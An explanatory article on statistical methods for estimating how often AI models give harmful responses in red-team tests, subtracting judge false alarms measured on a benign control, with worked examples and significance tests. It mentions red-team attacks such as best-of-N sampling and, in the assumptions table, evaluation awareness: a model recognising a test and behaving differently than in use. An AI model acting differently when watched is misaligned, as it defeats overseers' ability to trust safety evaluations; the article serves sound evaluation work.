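# Estimating the rate of harmful AI outputs from flagged counts and a benign control

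## Counting flagged outputs against a control

Red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it. People or other AI systems write prompts meant to draw out responses that the developer wants the system never to give, such as working instructions for a weapon. A red team can collect far more responses than anyone has time to read, so a judge marks each one as harmful or harmless. The judge is usually a second language model with written instructions, but it can also be a small trained classifier or a person. A response marked as harmful is called a flag. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Researchers routinely use this rate to claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes.

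Some flags are wrong. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for language models that take audio, compares its judge with human readers on 500 responses. The readers, who could not see the judge's verdicts, found 314 responses safe and 186 unsafe. The judge flagged 43 of the safe responses and missed 3 of the unsafe ones. About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm, mostly because the judge reacted to a response's topic even though its content was harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit, with 6,642 human labels on responses to red-team prompts, and concludes that judge errors inflate the measured success of many attacks.

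False alarms do the most damage where real harm is rare. Write $\theta$ for the harmful-output rate, the probability that a response is truly harmful. The judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one. As Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the flag rate to expect is then

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + \text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-\theta).$$

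If a model never produces a harmful response ($\theta = 0$) and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the red team should expect about 12 flags in 2,000 responses. A report that counted every flag as a harmful output would put the harmful-output rate at about 0.6%, when the true rate is zero.

As a control, the analyst runs the same judge on responses to benign prompts, which should contain little or nothing harmful, and uses the flags there to estimate how many false ones to expect among the red-team responses. A false-alarm rate from someone else's evaluation is not an adequate substitute, because the rate varies widely between judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested twenty judge configurations on harmless conversations between people and AI companions and found false-alarm rates from 3% to 90%. Results also depend on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to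 Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave the same judge model twelve versions of its instructions, and the measured harmful-response rate of the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Both samples therefore need an identical judge, including the wording of its prompt.

Laboratories already run benign prompts beside harmful ones, but they do so to check that the model still helps with legitimate requests. Anthropic, assessing its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, reported how often the model refused benign requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) pairs safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones. The subtraction requires the judge's error rate, so an over-refusal rate, which measures the tested model's mistakes, can't replace it. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns against confusing the two rates. The benign responses would often serve as a control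 if the laboratory also ran the harm judge on them.

### Pointing the telescope away

The arithmetic comes from gamma-ray astronomy. *Analysis Methods for Results in Gamma-Ray Astronomy* (Li and Ma, 1983) describes a typical observation, in which a photon detector points at a suspected source for a time $t_{\rm on}$ and counts $N_{\rm on}$ photons, then points away from it for a time $t_{\rm off}$ and counts $N_{\rm off}$ background photons. With $\alpha = t_{\rm on}/t_{\rm off}$, the product $\alpha N_{\rm off}$ estimates how many of the $N_{\rm on}$ photons are background. The apparent signal is the remainder, $N_{\rm on} - \alpha N_{\rm off}$.

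The background count also varies by chance, so an ordinary fluctuation can look like a source. Early gamma-ray astronomers often made this mistake. Li and Ma describe a 1973 reanalysis in which a very large number of reported sources could reasonably be explained as background fluctuations. They attribute many of the overstated results of their own time to faulty formulas for the uncertainty.

The background in ground-based gamma-ray telescopes closely resembles a judge's false alarms. These telescopes record flashes of light from particle showers in the atmosphere, most of which are set off by cosmic rays rather than gamma rays. Even for the Crab Nebula, a bright source, only about one recorded event in a thousand comes from the source, according to D'Amico (2022), in *Statistical Tools for Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*. Software then throws out events whose shape looks wrong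 for a gamma ray. For the Crab, this leaves roughly one background event for each gamma-ray event, according to Berge, Funk and Hinton (2006), in *Background Modelling in Very-High-Energy γ-ray Astronomy*. The remaining background consists of cosmic-ray showers that look like gamma rays, much as a false alarm is a harmless response that looks harmful to the judge. Berge and colleagues add that subtracting the background carelessly can produce an artificial source.

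Particle physicists have the same problem when they count events in a "sideband", a range of measurements next to the one where a new particle might appear. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, treat the two cases as exact analogues and call both the on/off problem. In red-teaming, the on sample is the set of responses to red-team prompts, and the off sample, or benign control, is the set of responses to benign prompts.

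### The model

Everything that follows rests on the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of counting $N$ events when events happen independently of one another and the expected number is $\lambda$:

$$P(N\mid\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{N}e^{-\lambda}}{N!}.$$

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count with an expected value of 12 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12}$, about 3.5. Over many repeats of the experiment, about 94% of the counts would be from 6 to 18.

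The Poisson distribution is only an approximation here, because it allows any number of flags, while 2,000 responses can yield at most 2,000. The difference is negligible when flags are rare. With a flag probability of 0.6% per response, the Poisson formula misstates the probability of any outcome by at most 0.6 percentage points. The approximation requires each response's flag probability to be small and the outcomes to be independent. The probabilities can differ between responses, as they will when some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a flagged response.

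The on/off model consists of two independent Poisson counts:

$$N_{\rm off}\sim \text{Poisson}(B), \qquad N_{\rm on}\sim \text{Poisson}(s+\alpha B).$$

The same background appears in both, scaled by $\alpha$, and only the on count contains the signal $s$.

| Symbol | At the telescope | In red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| $N_{\rm on}$ | photons counted while pointing at the source | flags among responses to red-team prompts |
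| $N_{\rm off}$ | photons counted while pointing away | flags among responses to benign prompts |
| $\alpha$ | time on the source divided by time off it | size of the on sample divided by size of the off sample |
| $B$ | expected background photons in the off count | expected flags in the control |
| $\alpha B$ | expected background photons in the on count | flags to expect in the on sample if red-team prompts drew no additional harm |
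| $s$ | expected photons from the source | expected flags from harm that the red-team prompts drew out |

Neither $s$ nor $B$ is known. The analyst wants $s$ and has to estimate $B$ along the way, which makes $B$ what statisticians call a nuisance parameter. The probability of the two observed counts together is the product of two Poisson terms, and D'Amico gives the values that make this product as large as possible: $N_{\rm off}$ for $B$, and for $s$ the excess,

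$$\hat{s} = N_{\rm on}-\alpha N_{\rm off}.$$

Plain subtraction is thus the maximum-likelihood estimate of the signal.

The exposure ratio $\alpha$ is defined more narrowly here than in the astronomers' papers. Berge and colleagues include in $\alpha$ any difference in how readily the telescope accepts events from the two regions, and they regard getting $\alpha$ right as the main difficulty. Here $\alpha$ is only a ratio of sample sizes. A separate factor, the background ratio $k$, accounts for any difference between the judge's false-alarm rates in the two samples. Plain subtraction amounts to setting $k = 1$.

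### Two sets of counts

Suppose that a red team writes 200 adversarial prompts and draws 10 responses to each, which makes an on sample of 2,000 responses. The judge flags 27 of them. For the control the team takes 400 benign prompts, again with 10 responses each, and the judge flags 24 of those 4,000 responses. The exposure ratio is $2{,}000/4{,}000 = 0.5$. Then

$$\alpha N_{\rm off} = 0.5\times 24 = 12, \qquad N_{\rm on}-\alpha N_{\rm off} = 27-12 = 15.$$

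The background is 12 flags and the excess is 15, or 0.75% of the 2,000 responses. Subtracting the control's flag rate of 0.60% from the raw rate of 1.35% gives the same answer. The raw rate is nearly twice the corrected one.

The subtraction estimates that the background accounts for 12 of the 27 flags and does not account for the other 15. It doesn't show which flags belong to which group, so nobody can use it to clear a particular response.

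In a second example, flags are rare. The sample sizes are as before, but the judge flags 4 responses in the on sample and 1 in the control. The background is now 0.5, the excess is 3.5 and the excess rate is 0.175%. The excess can be fractional because it estimates $s$, an expected number of harmful responses, which can take any value from zero up. The estimate can also be negative. If the judge had flagged nothing in the on sample, it would have been $-0.5$.

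A single control flag constrains $B$ only weakly. If the true value of $B$ were 4, the control would still produce one flag or none about 9% of the time. The expected background in the on sample would then be 2, and four or more flags would turn up there about one time in seven even with no additional harm. The larger counts are much harder to explain this way. Li and Ma's significance formulas measure how surprising an excess would be if there were only background. Li and Ma recommend the formulas for cases where both counts exceed about 10, which includes the 27 and 24 but not the 4 and 1.

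### All the harm, or the harm that attacks add

The excess can estimate either of two quantities, and the counts alone do not determine which.

If every flag in the control is a judge error, the scaled control count estimates only the false alarms in the on sample. Subtracting it from the on sample's flagged count then estimates all the truly harmful responses there that the judge caught. Astronomers arrange for this by choosing an off region that is, in D'Amico's words, "ideally void of any signal event".

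A benign prompt does not guarantee a harmless response, since models sometimes produce harmful text for people who did not ask for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the new model answered a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and an automated labeller graded the answers. OpenAI estimated that, in every 100,000 conversation turns, about 8.6 would violate its harassment policy and about 70 would violate its rules on sexual content. At the second rate, a control of 4,000 responses drawn from ordinary traffic would contain about three flags. Some of those would be grading errors, since OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A control built from carefully chosen harmless prompts should contain less real harm than ordinary traffic does, but not necessarily none.

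Suppose people read the 24 control flags in the running example and find that 4 are harmful. The other 20 are false alarms, which scale to 10 in the on sample. The estimate of all harmful responses among the 27 flags then rises from 15 to 17, a rate of 0.85%. The excess of 15 is still a correct estimate of the harm that adversarial prompting adds to what benign prompts would have produced anyway. The difference of 2 is the 4 harmful responses in the control, scaled by $\alpha$.

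The added harm is the right quantity for measuring what an attacker gains by attacking. Estimating the total rate at which a model answers red-team prompts harmfully requires adding back the harm in the control, so someone has to read the control flags. Reading two dozen flags takes an afternoon at most, so there is rarely a good excuse for not doing it.

### Per response, per prompt or per goal

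The 0.75% above is a rate per response. The rate could also be measured per prompt, counting a prompt once if any of its ten responses is flagged, or per goal, where a goal is what the attacker wants (say, a convincing phishing page) and several prompts may share it. The number of flagged responses does not determine either of these rates. The 27 flags could come from 27 different prompts, which is 13.5% of the 200, or from as few as 3, which is 1.5%. If the 200 prompts were ten phrasings each of 20 goals, the flags could cover a single goal or all 20.

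Most published attack success rates are rates per goal rather than per attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the second had one. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 succeeds about 98% of the time, so the two percentages measure different things and cannot be used to rank the methods. A single document may also mix units. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the share of fixed attacks that the model refused, its success in withstanding all $n$ attempts, and its success per query.

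The more responses a prompt gets, the more likely it is to have at least one false flag, just as it is more likely to have a real success. If errors are independent and 0.6% of harmless responses are flagged, a harmless prompt with ten responses has a 5.8% chance of at least one false flag. With 392 responses the chance is 91%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* documents this effect for best-of-N sampling, an attack that generates many responses to slightly altered copies of a prompt and keeps the one most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the rates were adjusted for how often human readers agreed with the judge's flags. A per-prompt rate therefore needs a control with the same number of responses per prompt, and $\alpha$ has to be a ratio of prompts if flagged prompts are being counted.

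The phrase "flagged sample" is also ambiguous, because people use it for both a set of suspicious prompts and a set of flagged responses. A company might pick suspicious-looking prompts from its traffic and run a new model on them. This produces an on sample, and most of the responses in it may be harmless. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover a flagged sample in the other sense, since readers saw only responses that an automated judge had already marked as harmful. The share of those responses that are actually harmful measures how far to trust a flag. It is neither the harmful-output rate nor the false-alarm rate, both of which need the unflagged responses in the denominator. Here, the on sample always means all the responses to red-team prompts, and a flag always applies to a response.

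### What the subtraction takes for granted

Astronomers state most of their assumptions openly. Knoetig (2014), in *Signal discovery, limits, and uncertainties with sparse On/Off measurements*, requires an off region that the observer chose beforehand as free of signal, an exposure ratio with negligible uncertainty, and independent Poisson counts, but warns that signal sometimes leaks into the off region. Berge and colleagues note that the classical method assumes the background is equal in both observations. Astronomers can meet these conditions fairly well, since they can observe an empty patch of sky at the same height above the horizon for the same length of time, and the source does not react to being watched. All of these conditions are harder to meet in red teaming, and applying the rate outside the test requires a further assumption.

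| Assumption | In the running example | How red teaming can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false-alarm rates | The judge errs as often on harmless red-team responses as on benign ones ($k=1$) | Responses to attacks dwell on dangerous topics or come out garbled |
| No harm in the control | All 24 control flags are judge errors | Models sometimes produce harm unprompted |
| Known $\alpha$ | 2,000 and 4,000 are the true sizes, in the same unit | Empty or unscored responses drop out unevenly |
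| Independent counts | Each response is a separate draw | Ten responses to one prompt tend to resemble one another |
| Sampling fixed in advance | The team settled on its prompts and sample sizes before seeing any flags | Attackers adapt to the model's answers and stop when they succeed |
| Same behaviour in tests as in use | The model responds to a red team as it would to a user | A model may recognise a test |

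Unequal false-alarm rates and a wrong $\alpha$ bias the excess, and collecting more responses does not reduce the resulting error in the rate. Harm in the control also biases an estimate of all harmful outputs, but not an estimate of the added harm. Similarity between responses does not bias the excess, but it makes the excess vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, so 15 flags are weaker evidence than they appear.

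Adaptive search changes which outputs the on sample represents. The multi-turn attackers that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra could probe the model and adjust their strategy to its answers. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a random sample. The last row of the table is more about how the result is used than about the subtraction. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits on what its alignment evaluations can show, and that limit would apply even to an excess computed without error.

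## Frequentist tests and intervals for the excess

If the red team repeated the whole exercise, with 2,000 new responses to its own prompts and 4,000 new control responses, the excess would probably not be 15 again. Frequentist statistics treats the true signal $s$ as fixed and judges a method by how often it would go wrong over many such repeats. A test goes wrong when it declares an excess real although there is only background, which is called a false rejection. An interval goes wrong when it misses the true value. (Bayesian estimates, which assign probabilities to $s$ itself, come in the next section.)

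### How much the excess varies

Since a Poisson count's variance equals its mean, the observed count also estimates its own variance. Multiplying a count by $\alpha$ multiplies its variance by $\alpha^2$. The variances of independent quantities add, even when one quantity is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the excess is therefore

$$\sqrt{N_{\rm on}+\alpha^2N_{\rm off}} = \sqrt{27+0.25\times 24} = \sqrt{33}\approx 5.7.$$

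Of the variance of 33, the on sample contributes 27 and the control 6. Even with an infinitely large control sample, the standard error would be $\sqrt{27}$, or 5.2. The actual standard error is $\sqrt{33}$, or 5.7, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval for $s$ of 3.7 to 26.3 flags, or 0.19% to 1.31% of the red-team responses.

Li and Ma list several shortcuts from published gamma-ray results that leave out part of this variation. Some experimenters divided the excess by the square root of the estimated background, which here would give $15/\sqrt{12}$, or 4.3 standard deviations. Others divided it by its own square root, which would give 3.9. Both values are higher than the defensible answers for these counts, which are all below 3.

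### A different standard error for a test

Testing for a signal requires knowing how large an excess chance would produce if there were no signal, so the spread must be calculated under that assumption. The 5.7 describes how much the excess varies if the 27 flags include a real signal, so the ratio 15/5.7 = 2.6 is not the significance.

With background only, the on count has mean and variance $\alpha B$, and the scaled control count has variance $\alpha^2B$. The variance of the excess is then $\alpha(1+\alpha)B$. Both counts now carry information about the same $B$, so the best estimate pools them:

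$$\hat B_0=\frac{N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}}{1+\alpha}=\frac{51}{1.5}=34.$$

If only background were present, the best estimate would be 34 flags in the control and 17 in the on sample. Putting $\hat B_0$ into the variance gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\alpha(N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off})}=\sqrt{25.5}$, about 5.05, and a significance of 2.97.

Cousins and colleagues give an example where confusing the two standard errors greatly understates the significance. Nine events occur where the well-measured background is 0.1. The estimated signal is about 9 ± 3, which appears to be only three standard deviations from zero. But a background of 0.1 would almost never produce nine events, so the correct significance is very high. A red team with a very accurate judge could easily face the same situation.

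### Li and Ma's likelihood ratio

The pooled standard error still treats the excess as normally distributed. Li and Ma's preferred formula, their equation 17, instead uses the Poisson probabilities to compare how well two explanations fit the pair of counts.

The first explanation allows a signal. Its best-fitting values are $\hat s = 15$ and $\hat B = 24$, so the expected counts equal the observed ones, 27 and 24. The second allows background only, and its best-fitting expected counts are 17 and 34. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of the data under the background-only explanation divided by the probability under the explanation with a signal. The factorials cancel because the data are the same in both. The exponentials cancel because both pairs of expected counts add up to 51. What remains is

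$$\lambda=\left(\frac{17}{27}\right)^{27}\left(\frac{34}{24}\right)^{24}\approx 0.016.$$

The observed counts are about 62 times as probable under the best-fitting model with a signal as under the best-fitting model without one. This ratio exaggerates the evidence for a signal, because the model with a signal has an extra parameter to adjust and so can never fit worse.

A theorem of Samuel Wilks supplies the correction. If there is only background and the counts are large, $-2\ln\lambda$ behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. Its square root can therefore be read directly as a number of standard deviations. In general form,

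$$S=\sqrt{2}\left\{N_{\rm on}\ln\left[\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{N_{\rm on}}{N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}}\right]+N_{\rm off}\ln\left[(1+\alpha)\frac{N_{\rm off}}{N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}}\right]\right\}^{1/2}.$$

For the running example, the two terms in the braces are $27\ln(27/17)=12.49$ and $24\ln(24/34)=-8.36$. They sum to 4.13, so $S=\sqrt{8.26}\approx 2.87$. The one-sided p-value, the probability that background alone would give a result at least this extreme, is about 0.002. The square root is positive even when the on sample has fewer flags than expected, so the analyst has to add a minus sign in that case.

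A p-value of 0.002 means that data at least this extreme would occur 0.2% of the time if the attacks drew out no harm. It is not the probability that the attacks drew out no harm. It applies to a single comparison chosen in advance, so a red team that tests many attacks and reports the best one needs a further correction.

Wilks's theorem holds only in the limit of large counts, so Li and Ma checked the formula by simulation. For each combination of background and $\alpha$, they generated about 100,000 pairs of counts with no signal, computed the significance of each pair and compared the results with a normal distribution. Dividing the excess by $\sqrt{N_{\rm on}+\alpha^2N_{\rm off}}$ gave significances that were too low when $\alpha$ was below 1 and too high when it was above 1. The pooled standard error was more accurate, and Li and Ma accept it for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The likelihood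 ratio agreed best with the normal distribution and was satisfactory for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10. It also worked at smaller counts than the other formulas, although Li and Ma still advise having more than about 10 in each sample.

More recent simulations suggest that this advice is cautious for a lenient test. Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, simulated a control five times the size of the on sample and tested the background-only explanation at a nominal 5% level. Li and Ma's formula gave false rejections at very nearly that rate once the expected background in the on sample exceeded 2.5, but it was unreliable when the expected background was below 0.5. The estimated background in the running example is 12, well above 2.5. In the second example, with 4 flags in the on sample and 1 in the control, it is 0.5, at the edge of the unreliable range.

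### An exact test

For small counts there is a test that needs no large-sample theorem. Suppose the analyst knows only that the two samples contain 51 flags in total. If there is only background, each of those flags falls in the on sample with probability

$$\frac{\alpha B}{\alpha B+B}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}=\frac13.$$

The unknown $B$ has cancelled. Given the total $n=N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}$, the on count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The p-value is the probability of getting at least $N_{\rm on}$ heads:

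$$p=\sum_{j=N_{\rm on}}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\right)^{n-j}.$$

For 27 of 51 flags this gives $p\approx 0.0030$, a significance of 2.75. Statisticians have had this test since 1940, but Cousins and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that had applied it directly to the on/off problem in gamma-ray astronomy or particle physics. Any package with a binomial distribution can compute it. Cousins and colleagues give an example for checking the code, in which an on count of 140 and a control count of 100, with a control 1.2 times the size of the on sample, should give $p = 4.19\times10^{-5}$ and a significance of 3.93.

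The second example can be done by hand. Of five flags, four are in the on sample, so

$$p = 5\left(\tfrac13\right)^4\left(\tfrac23\right)+\left(\tfrac13\right)^5=\frac{10}{243}+\frac{1}{243}=\frac{11}{243}\approx 0.045.$$

That is a significance of 1.7. Li and Ma's formula gives 2.14 for the same counts, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016.

| Significance computed from | 27 and 24 flags | 4 and 1 flags |
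|---|---|---|
| Excess over $\sqrt{N_{\rm on}+\alpha^2N_{\rm off}}$ | 2.61 | 1.70 |
| Excess over the pooled standard error | 2.97 | 2.21 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.87 | 2.14 |
| Exact binomial test | 2.75 | 1.69 |

The gap between 2.14 and 1.69 has two causes. Li and Ma's formula treats counts as continuous, which is a poor approximation for five flags. The exact test is conservative because it can only produce certain p-values. With five flags in total and $\alpha = 0.5$, the three smallest are 0.004, 0.045 and 0.21. At the 5% level, the test's actual risk of a false rejection is 4.5% with five flags, 1.8% with six, and zero with two, because no split of two flags gives a p-value below 0.05.

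Suppose both tests use a nominal 5% level. If the true background totals five flags, split one to two between the samples, the exact test falsely rejects in 2.6% of repeats and Li and Ma's formula in 7.1%. Because the exact test rejects less often, it also misses more real signals. If the on sample has an expected signal of 3.5 flags on top of a background of 0.5, the exact test detects the signal 57% of the time and Li and Ma's formula 75% of the time.

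### Which test to use

Cousins and colleagues compared methods in this way over a much wider range. Besides the exact test and the likelihood ratio, they examined a hybrid method popular in particle physics. The hybrid calculates an ordinary Poisson p-value for a known background, then averages it over a normal distribution representing the uncertainty in that background. For each method, they calculated the actual false-rejection rate on a 50 by 50 grid of background and control sizes, at claimed significances of 1.28, 3 and 5 standard deviations. They then converted that rate back into standard deviations to compare it with the claimed significance.

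The exact test never overstated significance, as the mathematics guarantees, but it could understate it badly at low counts. The likelihood ratio test overstated significance slightly over much of the grid, by at most about half a standard deviation. In the worst case, a reported significance of 3 standard deviations would really be about 2.5, and the false rejection rate would be 0.6% instead of 0.13%.

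The hybrid did much worse where the control was small, overstating the significance by as much as two standard deviations. Even with equal samples and an expected background of 100, a claimed significance of 5 standard deviations was actually 4.2, so false rejections were about 47 times as frequent as claimed. For the likelihood ratio at the same point, the actual significance was 4.99. In an artificial example with 200 flags in the on sample and 10 in a control a tenth of its size, the exact test gives 2.20 standard deviations, the likelihood ratio 2.38 and the hybrid 2.90.

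They recommend the exact test for general use because they consider overstating a result usually worse than understating it, and they advise routinely computing Li and Ma's formula as well. This advice suits red-teaming. In the running example the two methods give 2.75 and 2.87, which lead to the same conclusion. When the results differ as much as 1.7 and 2.14 do, there are too few flags to support a claim that depends on which method is right.

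### Intervals from the profile likelihood

A test checks whether an excess of zero is plausible. An interval contains every value of the excess $s$ that the data do not rule out. In *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, Rolke, López and Conrad build intervals by applying the likelihood-ratio test to each possible $s$.

The difficulty is again the unknown background. For each $s$ under test, the method uses whichever $B$ makes the observed counts most probable. Reducing the likelihood to a function of $s$ alone in this way gives the profile likelihood. The best $B$ has a closed form. With $c=N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}-(1+\alpha)s/\alpha$,

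$$\hat B(s)=\frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4(1+\alpha)N_{\rm off}\,s/\alpha}}{2(1+\alpha)}.$$

The expected counts are then $\mu_{\rm on}=s+\alpha\hat B(s)$ and $\mu_{\rm off}=\hat B(s)$, and

$$-2\ln\lambda(s)=2\left[\mu_{\rm on}-N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm on}\ln\frac{N_{\rm on}}{\mu_{\rm on}}+\mu_{\rm off}-N_{\rm off}+N_{\rm off}\ln\frac{N_{\rm off}}{\mu_{\rm off}}\right].$$

This expression is zero at $s=15$ and rises on both sides. The 95% interval contains every $s$ for which the expression is below 3.84, which is $1.96^2$. At $s=4.5$, the best-fitting $B$ is 29.8, the expected counts are 19.4 and 29.8, and the expression equals 3.86, so the lower end is about 4.5. The upper end is 27.3. As a share of the 2,000 responses, the interval runs from 0.23% to 1.37%.

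This interval is close to the 3.7 to 26.3 from the standard error, but shifted upwards because Poisson counts have a longer tail on the high side. The difference is larger when flags are rare. For counts of 4 and 1, the standard error gives an interval from $-0.5$ to 7.5, while the profile likelihood gives 0.28 to 8.85. Rolke and colleagues warn that nominal 90% intervals based on the curvature of the likelihood, such as the standard-error interval, can have true coverage below 50%. The profile-likelihood intervals had good coverage in their simulations, with only very small shortfalls.

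However, the interval for 4 and 1 excludes zero, which suggests some added harm. A two-sided 95% interval should exclude zero only when the one-sided p-value is below 0.025, and the exact test gives 0.045. The discrepancy arises because the interval is based on the likelihood ratio, which overstates the evidence at low counts.

An exact interval does exist for the ratio of the two flag rates. The binomial argument gives a range for the share of flags that fall in the on sample, which converts into a range for the ratio. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, describes the standard construction, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. In the running example, the on sample's flag rate is 2.25 times the control's, with a 95% interval from about 1.25 to 4.1. The ratio may suit some reports, but it does not give the rate of harmful outputs.

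### Negative excesses and zero counts

The on sample can have fewer flags than the scaled control by chance, which makes the estimated signal negative. The true signal cannot be negative, so the method has to produce a sensible upper limit from such an estimate.

When the estimated excess is negative, Rolke and colleagues let the analyst either measure the rise in $-2\ln\lambda$ from that estimate and set the lower limit to zero, or measure the rise from $s=0$. With 2 flags in the on sample and 15 in a control five times as large, the excess is $-1$, and the 95% upper limit is 3.35 by the first method and 3.6 by the second. Lundberg, Conrad and colleagues (2009), in *Limits, discovery and cut optimization for a Poisson process*, make the first method the default in their software because it has better coverage. If the on count is so low that even $s=0$ falls outside the interval, Rolke and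 colleagues raise the count one flag at a time until the upper limit is positive.

The calculation fails when a count is zero, because the log-likelihood becomes a straight line with no minimum. Rolke and colleagues instead compute the limits for counts of 1 and 2 and extend a straight line through them to 0. If the judge flagged nothing in the on sample and one response in the control, extrapolating from 1 and 2 on-sample flags gives an upper limit of about 2.2 harmful responses, or 0.11%. They admit that these repairs are ad hoc and justify them by the resulting coverage. Without the repair for zeros, some nominal 90% intervals from their second method covered the true value less than 68% of the time.

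The exact binomial test needs no correction. Three flags in the on sample and none in the control give $p=(1/3)^3=0.037$, and two flags and none give 0.11. With this $\alpha$, the on sample therefore needs at least three flags to reach the 5% level, even if the control has none.

### The Feldman-Cousins construction

Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, construct intervals that handle negative excesses without a later correction. They also address flip-flopping, their term for choosing between an upper limit and a two-sided interval after seeing the data. For example, an experimenter might quote an upper limit when the result is below three standard deviations and a two-sided interval when it is above. Either kind of interval is valid if the experimenter commits to it beforehand, but flip-flopping can reduce the coverage of nominal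 90% intervals to 85%. A red team flip-flops if it reports "no more than 0.2%" after a test with few flagged outputs and "between 0.3% and 1.4%" after a test with many.

Their construction assumes a known background $b$ in the on sample. For every possible signal $s$, it works out in advance which counts would be compatible with that signal:

1. For each count $n$, find the best signal that is physically possible, which is $n-b$ or zero, whichever is larger.
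2. Divide the probability of $n$ under $s$ by its probability under that best signal.
3. Accept counts in order, starting with the highest ratio, until their total probability under $s$ reaches the confidence level.

The interval consists of every $s$ whose accepted counts include the one observed. Feldman and Cousins work through an example with a background of 3 and a signal of 0.5. A count of zero then has a probability of only 3%, but its probability would be only 5% even with no signal. The ratio of the two is 0.61, which is high enough for zero to be accepted. Standard upper limits exclude it, so they can produce an empty interval. The Feldman-Cousins interval is never empty, and it changes from an upper limit to a two-sided range without the experimenter having to choose between them.

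For a count of 4 and a known background of 0.5, their tables give a 95% interval of 0.87 to 9.26, which excludes zero. But the red team does not know that the background is 0.5, and with only one control flag, a true background of 2 would not be very surprising. With a background of 2, the interval becomes 0 to 7.76, so the apparent evidence of a signal comes partly from treating the background as known.

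The running example has more than 20 flags, where the Poisson tables stop. Bevan's *TFeldmanCousins* (2001), a component of the physics software ROOT, computes limits by the same method. The counts are also large enough to use Feldman and Cousins's table for a normally distributed estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative. An excess of 15 with a standard error of 5.7 is 2.6 standard errors above zero, for which the table gives an interval of about 4.9 to 26.3. This version does allow for the uncertainty in the control, through the standard error.

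| 95% interval for $s$ | 27 and 24 flags | 4 and 1 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Excess ± 1.96 standard errors | 3.7 to 26.3 | −0.5 to 7.5 |
| Profile likelihood | 4.5 to 27.3 | 0.28 to 8.85 |
| Feldman-Cousins | 4.9 to 26.3 (normal approximation) | 0.87 to 9.26 (if the background is known to be 0.5) |

When the on sample contains no flags, the construction's upper limit falls as the expected background rises. At 90% confidence, the limit is 2.44 with no background and 1.08 with a background of 3. A red team whose judge often raises false flags, but happened to flag nothing, could therefore publish a tighter limit than a team with a perfect judge. The intervals still have correct coverage, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about which test was better.

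Feldman and Cousins recommend publishing the sensitivity next to the limit whenever the count is below the expected background. The sensitivity is the average upper limit that the same experiment would give if there were no signal. It is 2.44 with no background and 4.42 with a background of 3, so the team with no background correctly gets the lower value. Rolke and colleagues recommend the same for their own limits.

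### When flags are common

All of these formulas treat the counts as Poisson, which is safe when flags are rare. The exact variance of the number of flags among $n$ independent responses is $np(1-p)$, where $p$ is the flag rate, and the Poisson variance is $np$. The Poisson standard deviation is therefore too large by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. This overestimate is less than 1% at the running example's flag rates, 5% at a flag rate of 10%, and 41% at a flag rate of 50%.

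Red teams do meet such rates, as in the DeepSeek V3 evaluation described earlier. Suppose that the running example had twenty times as many flags in samples of the same size: 540 of 2,000 (27%) and 480 of 4,000 (12%). The excess is 300, and the Poisson standard error is $\sqrt{540+0.25\times480}$, or 25.7. With sample sizes $n_{\rm on}$ and $n_{\rm off}$, the binomial version is

$$\sqrt{N_{\rm on}\left(1-\frac{N_{\rm on}}{n_{\rm on}}\right)+\alpha^2N_{\rm off}\left(1-\frac{N_{\rm off}}{n_{\rm off}}\right)},$$

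which comes to 22.4. The Poisson formula makes the interval 15% too wide. The error is on the cautious side, but there is no reason to accept it, and switching to binomial methods once either flag rate passes about 10% is a sensible rule.

The problem is then an ordinary comparison of two proportions. Fisher's exact test replaces the binomial test. Both tests fix the total number of flags, but Fisher's also accounts for each response being flagged at most once. The profile likelihood works as before, with binomial probabilities instead of Poisson ones.

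The simple standard error remains unreliable when one sample is small or has almost no flags. If the judge flags none of 50 responses, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the analyst knew the flag rate to be exactly zero. Cousins calls intervals of this kind "potentially disastrous". He notes that Edwin Wilson had published a better approximation by 1927, which calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. For none of 50, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.1%.

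## Bayesian estimates of the excess

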